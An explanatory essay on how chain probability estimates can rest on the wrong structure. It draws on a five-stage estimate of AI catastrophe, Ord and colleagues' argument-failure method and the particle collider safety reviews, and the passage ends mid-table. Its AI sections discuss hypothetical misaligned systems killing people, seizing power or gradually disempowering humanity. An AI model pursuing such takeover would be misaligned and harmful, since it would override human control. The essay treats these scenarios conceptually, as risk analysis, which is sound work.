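# Accounting for the chance that a risk estimate is built on the wrong structure

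## What a chain of probabilities assumes

An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so people often estimate its probability by splitting the event into steps, judging how likely each step is, and multiplying the probabilities. The split is called a decomposition, and the product is called a chain estimate. People use chain estimates for many rare disasters, including the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity.

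A chain estimate can be wrong because someone judged the probability of a step too high or too low, or because the chain uses the wrong steps. Estimating each probability more carefully won't fix wrong steps. They are also hard to spot, because the multiplication works the same way whether or not the steps are right.

### The chain rule

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A happens once B has happened. The definition is a ratio: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Of all the cases in which B happens, it is the share in which A happens too. Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the probability of both events. For three events, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same step again:

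P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule gives the probability that any number of events all happen. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains it with a tree, where each branch carries the probability of taking that branch given the ones already taken, and the probability of reaching a tip is the product along the path. *Independence*, a set of university course notes by Tsun, applies the rule to a shuffled deck. The chance that the ace of spades is on top, the 10 of clubs second and the 4 of diamonds third is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50, because each draw leaves one card fewer. The events can go in any order, so a chain of five steps can be written in 120 ways, all with the same product if the conditional probabilities are right.

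The rule follows from the definition, so it holds whether or not the events influence one another. People often confuse it with a simpler formula, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), which is safe only when the events are independent, meaning that learning about some of them does not change the probability of the others. The textbook section *Multiplication rule* therefore warns readers to "be careful about what you are multiplying."

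Another of Tsun's examples shows how large the mistake can be. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 90%. Someone picks one of them at random and flips it three times. Before the first flip, each flip has a 60% chance of heads, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.216. The correct probability of three heads is 0.378. The first head is evidence that the 90% coin was picked, which raises the chance of heads on the next flip to 0.75, and after two heads the chance on the third is 0.84. The chain rule uses these updated probabilities, and 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 is 0.378. The probabilities rise because the observer has more evidence about which coin was picked, even though the coin stays the same. A forecaster who imagines that the early steps of a disaster have already happened is in the same position as this observer.

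The rule gives only the probability that all the listed steps happen. Someone still has to establish that the catastrophe happens when those steps do and not otherwise. Tsun gives the example of a small communication network in which a message can travel from A to D through B or through C, and every link works or fails independently. If each link works half the time, the route through B works 25% of the time, but the message arrives about 44% of the time because it can also go through C. Someone who reported 25% as the chance of arrival would have multiplied correctly but left out the second route.

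### A five-stage estimate of AI catastrophe

The running example comes from a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods, humanity will die. The reviewer, Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks the danger is real but the near-certainty is unwarranted. He later defended his view on the podcast Doom Debates. In the review, he lists five things that could prevent the disaster and gives each a probability.

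Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who sides with the book, paraphrased the five stages before publishing a long reply, and the blogger agreed that the paraphrase was accurate. The table follows that paraphrase. "Aligned" means that an AI system's aims are compatible with humanity's survival and control.

| Stage | What would prevent the disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Risk remaining |
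|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems that could decide to kill many people or seize power never come to exist | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | Such systems exist, but ordinary training leaves the large majority of them aligned, so that they pose no existential threat | 70% | 0.3 | 27% |
| 3 | Ordinary training falls short, but researchers invent other methods, developers choose to use them, and they work | 70% | 0.3 | 8.1% |
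| 4 | No alignment method is enough, but people catch the systems behaving alarmingly, shut them down and ban them worldwide, which buys time to solve the problem | 60% | 0.4 | 3.2% |
| 5 | People fail to catch or ban them, but advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 | 2.6% |

The percentages are chances of safety, so the estimate multiplies their complements: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or about one in forty. The blogger notes that each figure is conditional on the other safeguards having failed. The last factor, 0.8, is his probability that AI defeats humanity given that people have built it, have not aligned it and have not stopped it after a near miss. The calculation therefore has the correct form for the chain rule, though Harms disputes whether the numbers reflect those conditions.

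Most of the optimism in these figures comes from stage 2, ordinary training, where 63 percentage points of the tree's total probability end safely. Another 19 points end safely at stage 3, 10 at stage 1, about 5 at stage 4 and less than 1 at stage 5.

The original review agrees with the table on every number, but its wording is looser, and some of the differences affect what a reader is being asked to judge:

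- Stage 1 has no deadline in the review. The blogger told Harms that he meant any time up to the very distant future. So the 10% is not the chance of getting through this century without such systems. It does include the chance of a global ban.
- Stage 2 in the review depends on "enough reinforcement learning". The blogger explained that "enough" is whatever amount developers will need anyway to get a highly capable system. He also refers to RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. In the discussion under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which is Harms's essay, a reader called 1a3orn argued that the blogger was using RLHF as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that he should have checked. Another reader thought the review was not consistent enough to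 support that reading.
- Stage 3 in the review is about whether people are "able to solve alignment". The agreed version is more demanding, since developers also have to adopt the solution.
- Stage 4 in the review is a shutdown after a near miss. In the agreed version a worldwide ban has to follow and hold for long enough. The review's list has 60% here, while a later passage puts it at around the odds of a coin flip.

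The disagreement over RLHF determines which methods count at stage 3. If stage 2 covers every current method, all of them have failed by stage 3, and only new ideas count. If stage 2 covers only human feedback, several existing techniques are still available. The same 70% estimate could be sensible on one reading and much too high on the other.

### Four ways the structure can be wrong

Four kinds of error can affect a chain estimate even when its author has thought hard about every number.

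- The author may judge the steps as if they were unrelated, writing "given the earlier failures" beside a step but supplying the number that would have come to mind without them.
- The categories may shape the numbers: stages 2 and 3 together amount to a 91% chance that some alignment method works, and a person asked for that probability in a single question might not have said 91%.
- The list may leave out routes to the catastrophe (unlisted pathways), such as people deliberately using an obedient AI to cause it.
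- The argument may be mistaken, in its theory, its model or its calculation, so badly that the resulting number is no guide to the risk. This is argument failure.

These can occur together, and they do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. Leaving out a pathway can only make the estimate too low. Treating steps as unrelated made the answer too low in the coin example, but it makes the answer too high when one step makes the next less likely. A mistaken argument can make the estimate too high or too low.

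### Doubt about a value and doubt about the form

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model. The blogger's estimate has plenty of it. He first put the chance that AI could defeat humanity at 70%, then raised it to 80% after learning that an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) could probably run on a personal computer. That change raised the result from 2.3% to 2.6%. Replacing the 60% at stage 4 with his coin flip would raise it to 3.2%. Each change alters one factor, but the estimate is still five factors multiplied together.

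Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model. It includes doubt about whether there should be five factors (stages 2 and 3 may not be separate events, for example), whether a catastrophe could happen in a way that bypasses all five, and how the factors affect one another. Whether stage 2 deserves 60% or 80% is a question about a value within the model, not about its structure.

People usually express doubt about a chain estimate by putting a range around each step. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* read the estimate this way, taking wide error bars to be implicit in any probability tree. If all five safety figures are ten percentage points too low, the risk is 0.7%. If all five are ten points too high, it is 7.2%, about ten times as much.

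But every value in the spread comes from multiplying the same five factors. Harms points out that the blogger puts the chance of people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%, higher than his figure for the disaster in his chain. That is also above the top of the range. The blogger is consistent, because he offers 2.6% as the risk from misaligned AI only and reports the other risk separately. But a reader would be wrong to quote 2.6%, or even "0.7% to 7.2%", as the total risk from AI. Widening the ranges to twenty points would raise the upper end to 15%. The result would include 8% only by luck, because the extra width reflects doubt about the five listed steps and carries no information about a route that isn't among them.

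Wide ranges also change the headline figure less than people tend to expect. If the doubts about the five steps are independent and each range averages out at the stated value, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the overall risk stays at 2.6% however wide the ranges are. The result changes when the doubts are linked, as the two coins show. On each flip, the chance of heads is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. If someone picks a coin afresh before every flip, the probability of three heads is 0.216. If the same coin is used for all three, it is 0.378. The range on each flip is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the flips are connected, which is part of the model's form.

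The AI estimate may well have a counterpart to the single coin. Stages 2 and 3 both depend on whether methods that work on today's systems keep working on far more capable ones, and five separate ranges can't represent a fact that affects two stages at once.

Argument failure is the hardest of the four to express as a range. The blogger's 70% for stage 2 rests largely on the idea that rewarding a system for good behaviour in more and more environments produces one that behaves well in general, as food and shocks train a rat. Someone who accepts this idea but is unsure of the exact figure might write "60% to 80%". If the idea is wrong, the true figure may lie far outside that range, because the range came from the same reasoning as the 70%.

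## The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose experts study a possible catastrophe and report a probability of one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a reader should not simply adopt that number. The experts have estimated how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound, and the argument may contain a flaw they missed. Adding a step to allow for mistakes doesn't remove the problem, because the longer argument could also be mistaken.

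Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The experts supply P(X given A), but the reader needs P(X). Since the argument is either sound or unsound,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

The result is a weighted average of two probabilities. The experts' figure gets a weight equal to the chance that their argument is sound, and the remaining weight goes to the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

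In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, and they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They suppose that the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also low, at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

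Almost none of that total comes from the experts' figure. If they had reported one in a trillion, or called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be about one in a million. Ord gives a historical example in the blog post *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. Physicists of the late nineteenth century would have put the chance of an experiment curving space and time at zero, and would have said the same about lasers, because Newtonian mechanics allows neither.

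### Theory, model and calculation

P(not-A) is hard to judge as a single figure, so Ord and colleagues consider three conditions: the theories behind the argument are adequate (T), the model built from them is adequate (M), and the calculation is correct (C).

A theory, in their sense, is general background knowledge, too broad to answer a particular question by itself. A model applies it to one case. To find the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, someone might take Newtonian mechanics as the theory. The model would contain the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, along with decisions about what to leave out, such as the other planets. The calculation then turns the model into a probability. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newtonian mechanics can be adequate for asteroids and inadequate for electrons in an atom. The probability that the whole argument is sound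 is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

Calculation errors can be simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones.

Ord and colleagues give the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 as an example of a failed model. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the device produced 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

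Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years. He did not account for the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

Kelvin's case also shows why the formula uses P(M given T) instead of P(M). His model was poor because his theory left out radioactive heat. A geologist who left it out today would also have a poor model, but the theory would not be at fault, since it now covers radioactive heat. Judging the failure rates of theories and models separately and multiplying the results would count Kelvin's one omission twice.

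Ord and colleagues treat the calculation as independent of the other two, because a sum can be right whatever it is about. That is reasonable for a slip of arithmetic. But they also warn that people who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. The same people may stop checking their sums once they get that answer, which would make the calculation more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong.

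These two cases show that able people make such mistakes, and Castle Bravo shows that they can make them even when they know lives are at stake. The cases can't show how often this happens, because Ord and colleagues chose them for having gone wrong. A commenter in a later online discussion objected that Kelvin's error is a reason to distrust physics now only if physicists have learned nothing since. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that today's physicists should be compared with past scientists who knew their predecessors' mistakes and meant to avoid them, and that Kelvin may have been one of those scientists.

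In the five-stage AI estimate, the multiplication is easy to check, so P(C) is close to 1. The doubt is about the theory (that rewarded good behaviour generalises) and the model (the five separate stages). Someone who gave the theory an 80% chance of being right, and the model an 87.5% chance if the theory is right, would have a P(A) of 70%. That leaves a 30% chance that the argument fails, three hundred times the figure in the one-in-a-billion example.

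### When the estimate is not tiny

Ord and colleagues intend their method mainly for very small probabilities. They say that correcting a moderate estimate might only change it from 10% to 10.001%. This assumes that arguments rarely fail. If the argument has a 30% chance of failing, the correction can be large and can raise or lower the estimate.

If a chain estimate is 5% and the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, the cases in which it is sound contribute 70% of 5%, or 3.5 percentage points, to the total risk. How much the other cases add depends on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is wrong. The table compares this estimate with the one-in-a-billion example.

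| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Estimate of one in a billion, 0.1% chance of failure | Estimate of 5%, 30% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 in a billion | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in a million | 3.53% |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 | 9.5% |

Doubt about the argument raises the estimate if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is wrong than when it is right, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. An estimate of one in a billion can barely fall, so nearly any doubt raises it. An estimate of 5% can move either way. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% when the argument is wrong, doubt can multiply the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand or cut the 5% estimate by almost a third, depending on how likely the argument is to be wrong.

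The reader therefore needs a way to choose P(X given not-A). Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, recommends going back towards what one would have believed without the argument. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it also has to allow for a bug in the program, a confused modeller, or a staff member who published the figures beside the wrong names. If the model is broken, a reader who knows nothing else about the election is back at 50%.

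The starting point can be far from 50%. If Bob has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion before anyone makes an elaborate argument. The lottery may be rigged, but it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so that possibility doesn't change the estimate.

Alexander also calculates that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can let it reduce a probability by a factor of a hundred at most, because the original probability still applies in the 1% of cases where the argument is unsound. His most extreme example comes from an online discussion of creationism. The writer had calculated the odds against the proteins of a living cell coming together by pure chance as 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and gave those as the odds that God created the cell. Alexander thinks the arithmetic may well be right, but the writer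 wrongly assumed that pure chance is the only alternative to a creator, and a more precise calculation would not have revealed that mistake.

Returning to one's initial opinion isn't always right when an argument fails, because the failure can itself be evidence. If rewards turn out not to produce general good behaviour, stage 2 of the AI estimate is affected most. If its chance of preventing the disaster drops from 70% to 10% while the other stages keep their figures, the risk is 7.8%. If stage 3 also drops to 10%, because new methods meet the same obstacle, the risk is 23%. Someone who initially thought AI catastrophe very unlikely should not return to that opinion after learning that a main reason for optimism was mistaken.

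The reader also has to use the same standard of failure for both unknowns. If every mistake counts as failure, P(not-A) is high, but most mistakes are harmless and leave the risk close to the experts' estimate. If only a flaw that makes the estimate useless counts, P(not-A) is lower and the risk after failure may be very different. Combining P(not-A) from the first standard with the risk from the second would exaggerate the correction.

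### Replacing the number and adding to it

People often confuse argument failure with an unlisted pathway. When the argument fails, a different estimate has to replace the one from the chain. When the chain leaves out a pathway, its estimate may be exactly right for the pathway it describes, and the omitted pathway adds to the risk.

Let c be the chain estimate, q the chance that the argument fails, r the chance of catastrophe if it fails, and u the chance that an unlisted pathway leads to the catastrophe.

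- Replacing: P(X) = (1 − q) × c + q × r
- Adding: P(X) = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − u)

The formula for replacing is the weighted average again. The formula for adding gives the chance that at least one of the two routes leads to the catastrophe, assuming they are independent. If the chain estimate is 5% and the unlisted route adds a 3% chance, the total is 7.85%. If the two routes can't both happen, the total is 8%. If they tend to happen together, it is lower, but not below the 5% chance from the chain alone.

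Using the wrong formula can understate the total risk. The blogger gives separate figures for misaligned AI (2.6%) and deliberate misuse (about 8%). If the two risks are independent, the total is 10.4%. A reader who instead treated misuse as a way for the argument to fail, and gave it a weight of 30%, would get 0.7 × 2.6% + 0.3 × 8%, or 4.2%, which is about half the risk from misuse alone.

The opposite mistake is to add the risk from failed cases to the chain's estimate without reducing that estimate. If the chain gives a risk of 5%, the argument has a 30% chance of failing, and the risk after failure is 20%, the failed cases contribute 6 percentage points. Adding these to the full 5% gives 11% instead of 9.5%, because it still counts the chain's estimate in the cases where the argument has failed. When an estimate needs both corrections, one adds the pathway to the chain before averaging,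 because r already covers every way the catastrophe could happen once the argument has failed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence that runs from a hazardous use of AI through large-scale harm and failed intervention to a civilisation-wide catastrophe from which humanity doesn't recover. It also describes an easily overlooked pathway with no acute disaster, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems little by little until they have permanently lost their influence over the future. An estimate that multiplies the steps of the disaster sequence could be right about every step and still leave out the gradual pathway. It needs a second term for that pathway, unless there is a reason to set the term at zero.

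### Objections

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of error should raise an extremely low risk estimate, because practically every alternative is higher. Many readers object that if the experts may be wrong, the true risk could as easily be lower than they think. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in general, but not for extremely low ones, and they add that the same reasoning lowers extremely high ones. Someone whose argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, but who allows a 10% chance that the argument fails and would then say 50%, should report about 94%. For a 5% estimate the objection is correct, and whether to adjust up or down depends on a judgment about P(X given not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

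The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog under the title *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). A reader called Randall commented that a failed proof of safety doesn't make something dangerous. If he published a paper arguing that a pink unicorn won't impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of impalement would not be one in 10,000. He is right that the chance of error shouldn't be quoted as the risk. The formula multiplies the one in 10,000 by the chance of impalement if the paper is wrong, which is tiny.

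In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) tells courts that the chance of error makes a very low computed probability "virtually meaningless", and proposes that judges use qualitative reasoning instead. He comes close to mistaking doubt about a low estimate for evidence of substantial danger. A judge could fairly conclude that such a number proves little, but would need a separate reason to think disaster likely if the experts are wrong before concluding that the danger is substantial.

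Others worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. Rob Adams, another of Schneier's readers, answered with a parody. He proposed the "pencilet", a theory on which a pencil dropped fast enough turns all matter into pencil. He gave physicists a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong to reject it, and the theory a one in ten chance of being true if they were. That makes one in 100,000, and he announced that the expected deaths were in the millions. (With six billion people, his figures give 60,000.)

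The parody's weak point is its figure of one in ten. Sandberg (2008), in *It is hard not to write satire*, says that people have to judge a scenario by how plausible it was to begin with. A coherent scenario that fits physical theories nobody has yet ruled out deserves a higher probability than a claim that a particle accelerator might create killer tomatoes. By that standard, the chance of pencilets is negligible even if the physicists' particular arguments against them are bad. But Sandberg admits that even tiny probabilities can matter when the stakes are global, and he sees no rational way to say which of the countless barely possible risks are safe to ignore. His rule therefore leaves many cases between the plausible and the absurd to individual judgment.

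The method also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and that readers should take reported probabilities at face value. In the original example, the probability becomes 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the experts' estimate, because the original correction was so large. The same 90% doubt would reduce a correction from 5% to 9.5% to one from 5% to 5.45%, a difference few people would act on.

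For moderate estimates, the most important objection is that nobody knows the two new numbers. One of Schneier's readers called them "nearly impossible to determine". Another, Carlo Graziani, compared the method to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable alien civilisations by multiplying factors that are mostly guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values can't be obtained but think crude ones are enough. For very small estimates they are right. Even if the one in a million in their example were a hundred times too high, the total would still be about ten times the experts' figure. With a 5% estimate, equally crude guesses can change whether the correction raises or lowers it.

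Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model with four layers of protection against AI catastrophe. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. He then adds a catch-all for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of failing as well halves the risk to about 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and probably none for the total risk either. His example shows that the estimate depends heavily on how one divides up the unknown possibilities. It gives less support to his wider conclusion, because the drop to 0.39% relies on an optional assumption that every newly discovered possibility has a 50% chance of failing.

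According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper on a workshop about the field's technical foundations, analysts of catastrophic AI risk usually convey doubts about structure through narrative discussion or by exploring several scenarios. Without numbers for those doubts, a reader who has to make a decision has only the chain estimate to work with. Using it unchanged amounts to assuming either that the argument can't fail or that its failure wouldn't change the risk.

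Instead of guessing P(X given not-A), one can ask how high it would have to be to change a decision. Ord and colleagues do this with particle colliders, starting from a limit on acceptable expected deaths. For the 5% chain with a 30% chance of failure, suppose that someone would act differently if the total risk were above 8%. The 70% chance that the argument is sound contributes 3.5 percentage points, so the 30% chance that it fails would have to contribute more than 4.5, which requires P(X given not-A) to be above 15%. It is often easier to judge whether a risk is above 15% than to estimate it exactly.

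## The safety reports for particle colliders as a worked case

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the safety reports for two particle colliders, machines that accelerate beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smash them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) is at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how physicists there strip gold atoms to their nuclei and send them in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is at CERN, a laboratory near Geneva. It started up in 2008, mainly to collide protons, and reaches much higher energies than RHIC.

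Critics worried about three events:

- Strange matter: ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and matter that also contains a third, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of it is a strangelet. If it had a negative charge, it could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.
- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and kill everything in its path.
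- Black holes: a collision might squeeze enough energy into a tiny space to form a black hole, which could then swallow the Earth from inside.

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding with one another, and with planets and stars, for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, one should have happened already. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues applied this argument to vacuum decay in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety review for Brookhaven. They estimated that about 10 to the power of 47 natural collisions between iron nuclei had occurred at RHIC's energies in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. The plan for RHIC was 200 billion gold collisions over ten years. Even allowing for the rarity of gold in cosmic rays, they put the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay below one in 50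 trillion trillion.

### The strangelet estimate

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) explains why the comparison with nature is harder for strangelets. A strangelet produced when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit another nucleus. At RHIC two equal beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. The Moon's long survival therefore doesn't fully test the risk at RHIC.

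Dar and colleagues looked instead at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. The measured flux of cosmic rays then gives the number of slow strangelets that have built up in space over 10 billion years.
2. Those strangelets drift into the gas that forms stars. A star like the Sun would contain, on average, 10 million billion times p of them.
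3. A strangelet would destroy its star in something like a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, that would happen 25 million billion times p times a year.
4. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed an extra 50%. That limits p to one in 10 billion billion.
5. RHIC would make 20 billion collisions a year, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below 2 in a billion per year.

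Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full derivation. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. That 0.3% is P(not-A), not the risk itself. Its contribution to the risk stays below 2 in a billion only if P(X given not-A) is under about one in 1.5 million. The error rate per step is an assumption, though, and Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout, so their bound would still hold despite many possible errors.

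Jaffe and colleagues describe a kind of strangelet on which the supernova record would put no limit. It decays on its own, but only after more than a ten-millionth of a second. In space it would vanish long before it reached a star, while at RHIC it might last long enough to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more assumptions under which the bounds fail. But Jaffe and colleagues point out that an assumption that defeats a bound doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They relied mainly on theory, which suggests that strange matter is probably unstable in small lumps, almost certainly has a positive charge, and would rarely form in such collisions.

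The bound also depends heavily on the machine. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for lead collisions at the LHC, where the beam energy is about 30 times RHIC's. With a similar number of collisions, that would weaken the bound to roughly one in 10,000 per year. They advised physicists to find a better argument before those experiments.

### Mistakes that critics found

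Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this doesn't follow. At the bound of 2 in a billion a year, 500 million years of running would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, so the bound allows a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found a worse example in the first version of the Brookhaven review. Its weakest bound, based on the Moon's survival, allowed a chance of catastrophe as high as one in 10,000 over RHIC's ten years, which the review described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." The review dropped such descriptions after Kent complained, and a refined calculation lowered the weakest bound to one in 100,000. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly based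 on the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it.

Kent later guessed at the cause of the confusion. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon almost certainly would not have survived. If RHIC's risk were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival rules out near-certain disaster but is very weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000. Kent himself had mistakenly doubled the review's weakest bound, and he corrected the figure in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried it.

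These mistakes are hard to classify as errors of theory, model or calculation. The physicists derived their bounds from the stated assumptions but misjudged what the bounds implied, so checking only the derivation would not have revealed the problem.

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a gap in the reasoning in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* People can only observe that their own planet has survived. Even if vacuum decay typically wiped out a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would find no such event in their past. This undermines the vacuum-decay bound most, because a change spreading at the speed of light arrives without warning. It weakens the supernova argument much less, because astronomers can watch other stars explode.

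Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to repair the gap. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests less than one natural catastrophe per billion years. For strangelets and black holes, they pointed to the survival of other planets and very old stars. They then assumed, following the Brookhaven review, that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

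Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair had its own error. A late formation date is informative only if the catastrophe can also stop a planet from forming, and a strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, where the assumption is more reasonable. Kent's other objection still applies to that version. On the review's most cautious assumptions, natural disasters are only ten times as frequent as accelerator disasters, and the bound becomes one in 10 billion.

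### Three arguments about black holes

Johnson recounts how the argument that black holes posed no risk at colliders changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In its 2003 report, CERN argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a predicted process that nobody had confirmed by experiment. A pioneer of the theory questioned the prediction the following year, and CERN commissioned new work.

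The result was a paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. It has three main arguments, each of which assumes that the one before has failed:

1. Microscopic black holes decay almost instantly. Several derivations besides Hawking's support this, and quantum mechanics generally requires heavy objects to decay unless a conservation law protects them.
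2. Suppose they don't decay. Most would start with an electric charge or its nuclear equivalent, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth or the Sun, which have survived. Only neutral black holes could be harmless in nature and dangerous at the LHC. But black holes lose their charge through a process that follows the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so they should not be able to do one without the other.
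3. Suppose they are stable and neutral anyway. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions begin to affect gravity. If it is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to do significant damage to the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that quickly destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense old stars. Astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old.

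The two ranges in the third argument overlap, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

The second argument is a particularly good backup for the first. If the quantum principles behind Hawking radiation are wrong, black holes may be stable, but they will probably also keep their charge, and then the survival of the Earth and the Sun counts as evidence of safety. The third argument relies on how gravity and matter behave at distances much larger than the black hole, where physicists have tested the laws thoroughly. But it also needs reliable figures for cosmic rays and the ages of stars. The second argument depends on cosmic rays too, so the two could share a flaw.

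The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed the conclusion, and Johnson notes that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. Giddings and Mangano's analysis also has to be redone for more powerful machines. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid it for a proposed successor and added ways black holes could form in space that earlier work had not considered.

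### How much risk is acceptable

Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is no significant risk, but they give no probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards from a limit on expected deaths.

Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. Then P(X) must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance that the safety argument is unsound is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster in that case must be below 0.15%, or one in 650. Ord and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrative. The table shows how the largest acceptable P(X given not-A) changes with the other two inputs.

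| Acceptable expected deaths | P(not-A) of 1 in 1,000 | P(not-A) of 1 in 10,000 | P(not-A) of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6.5 |
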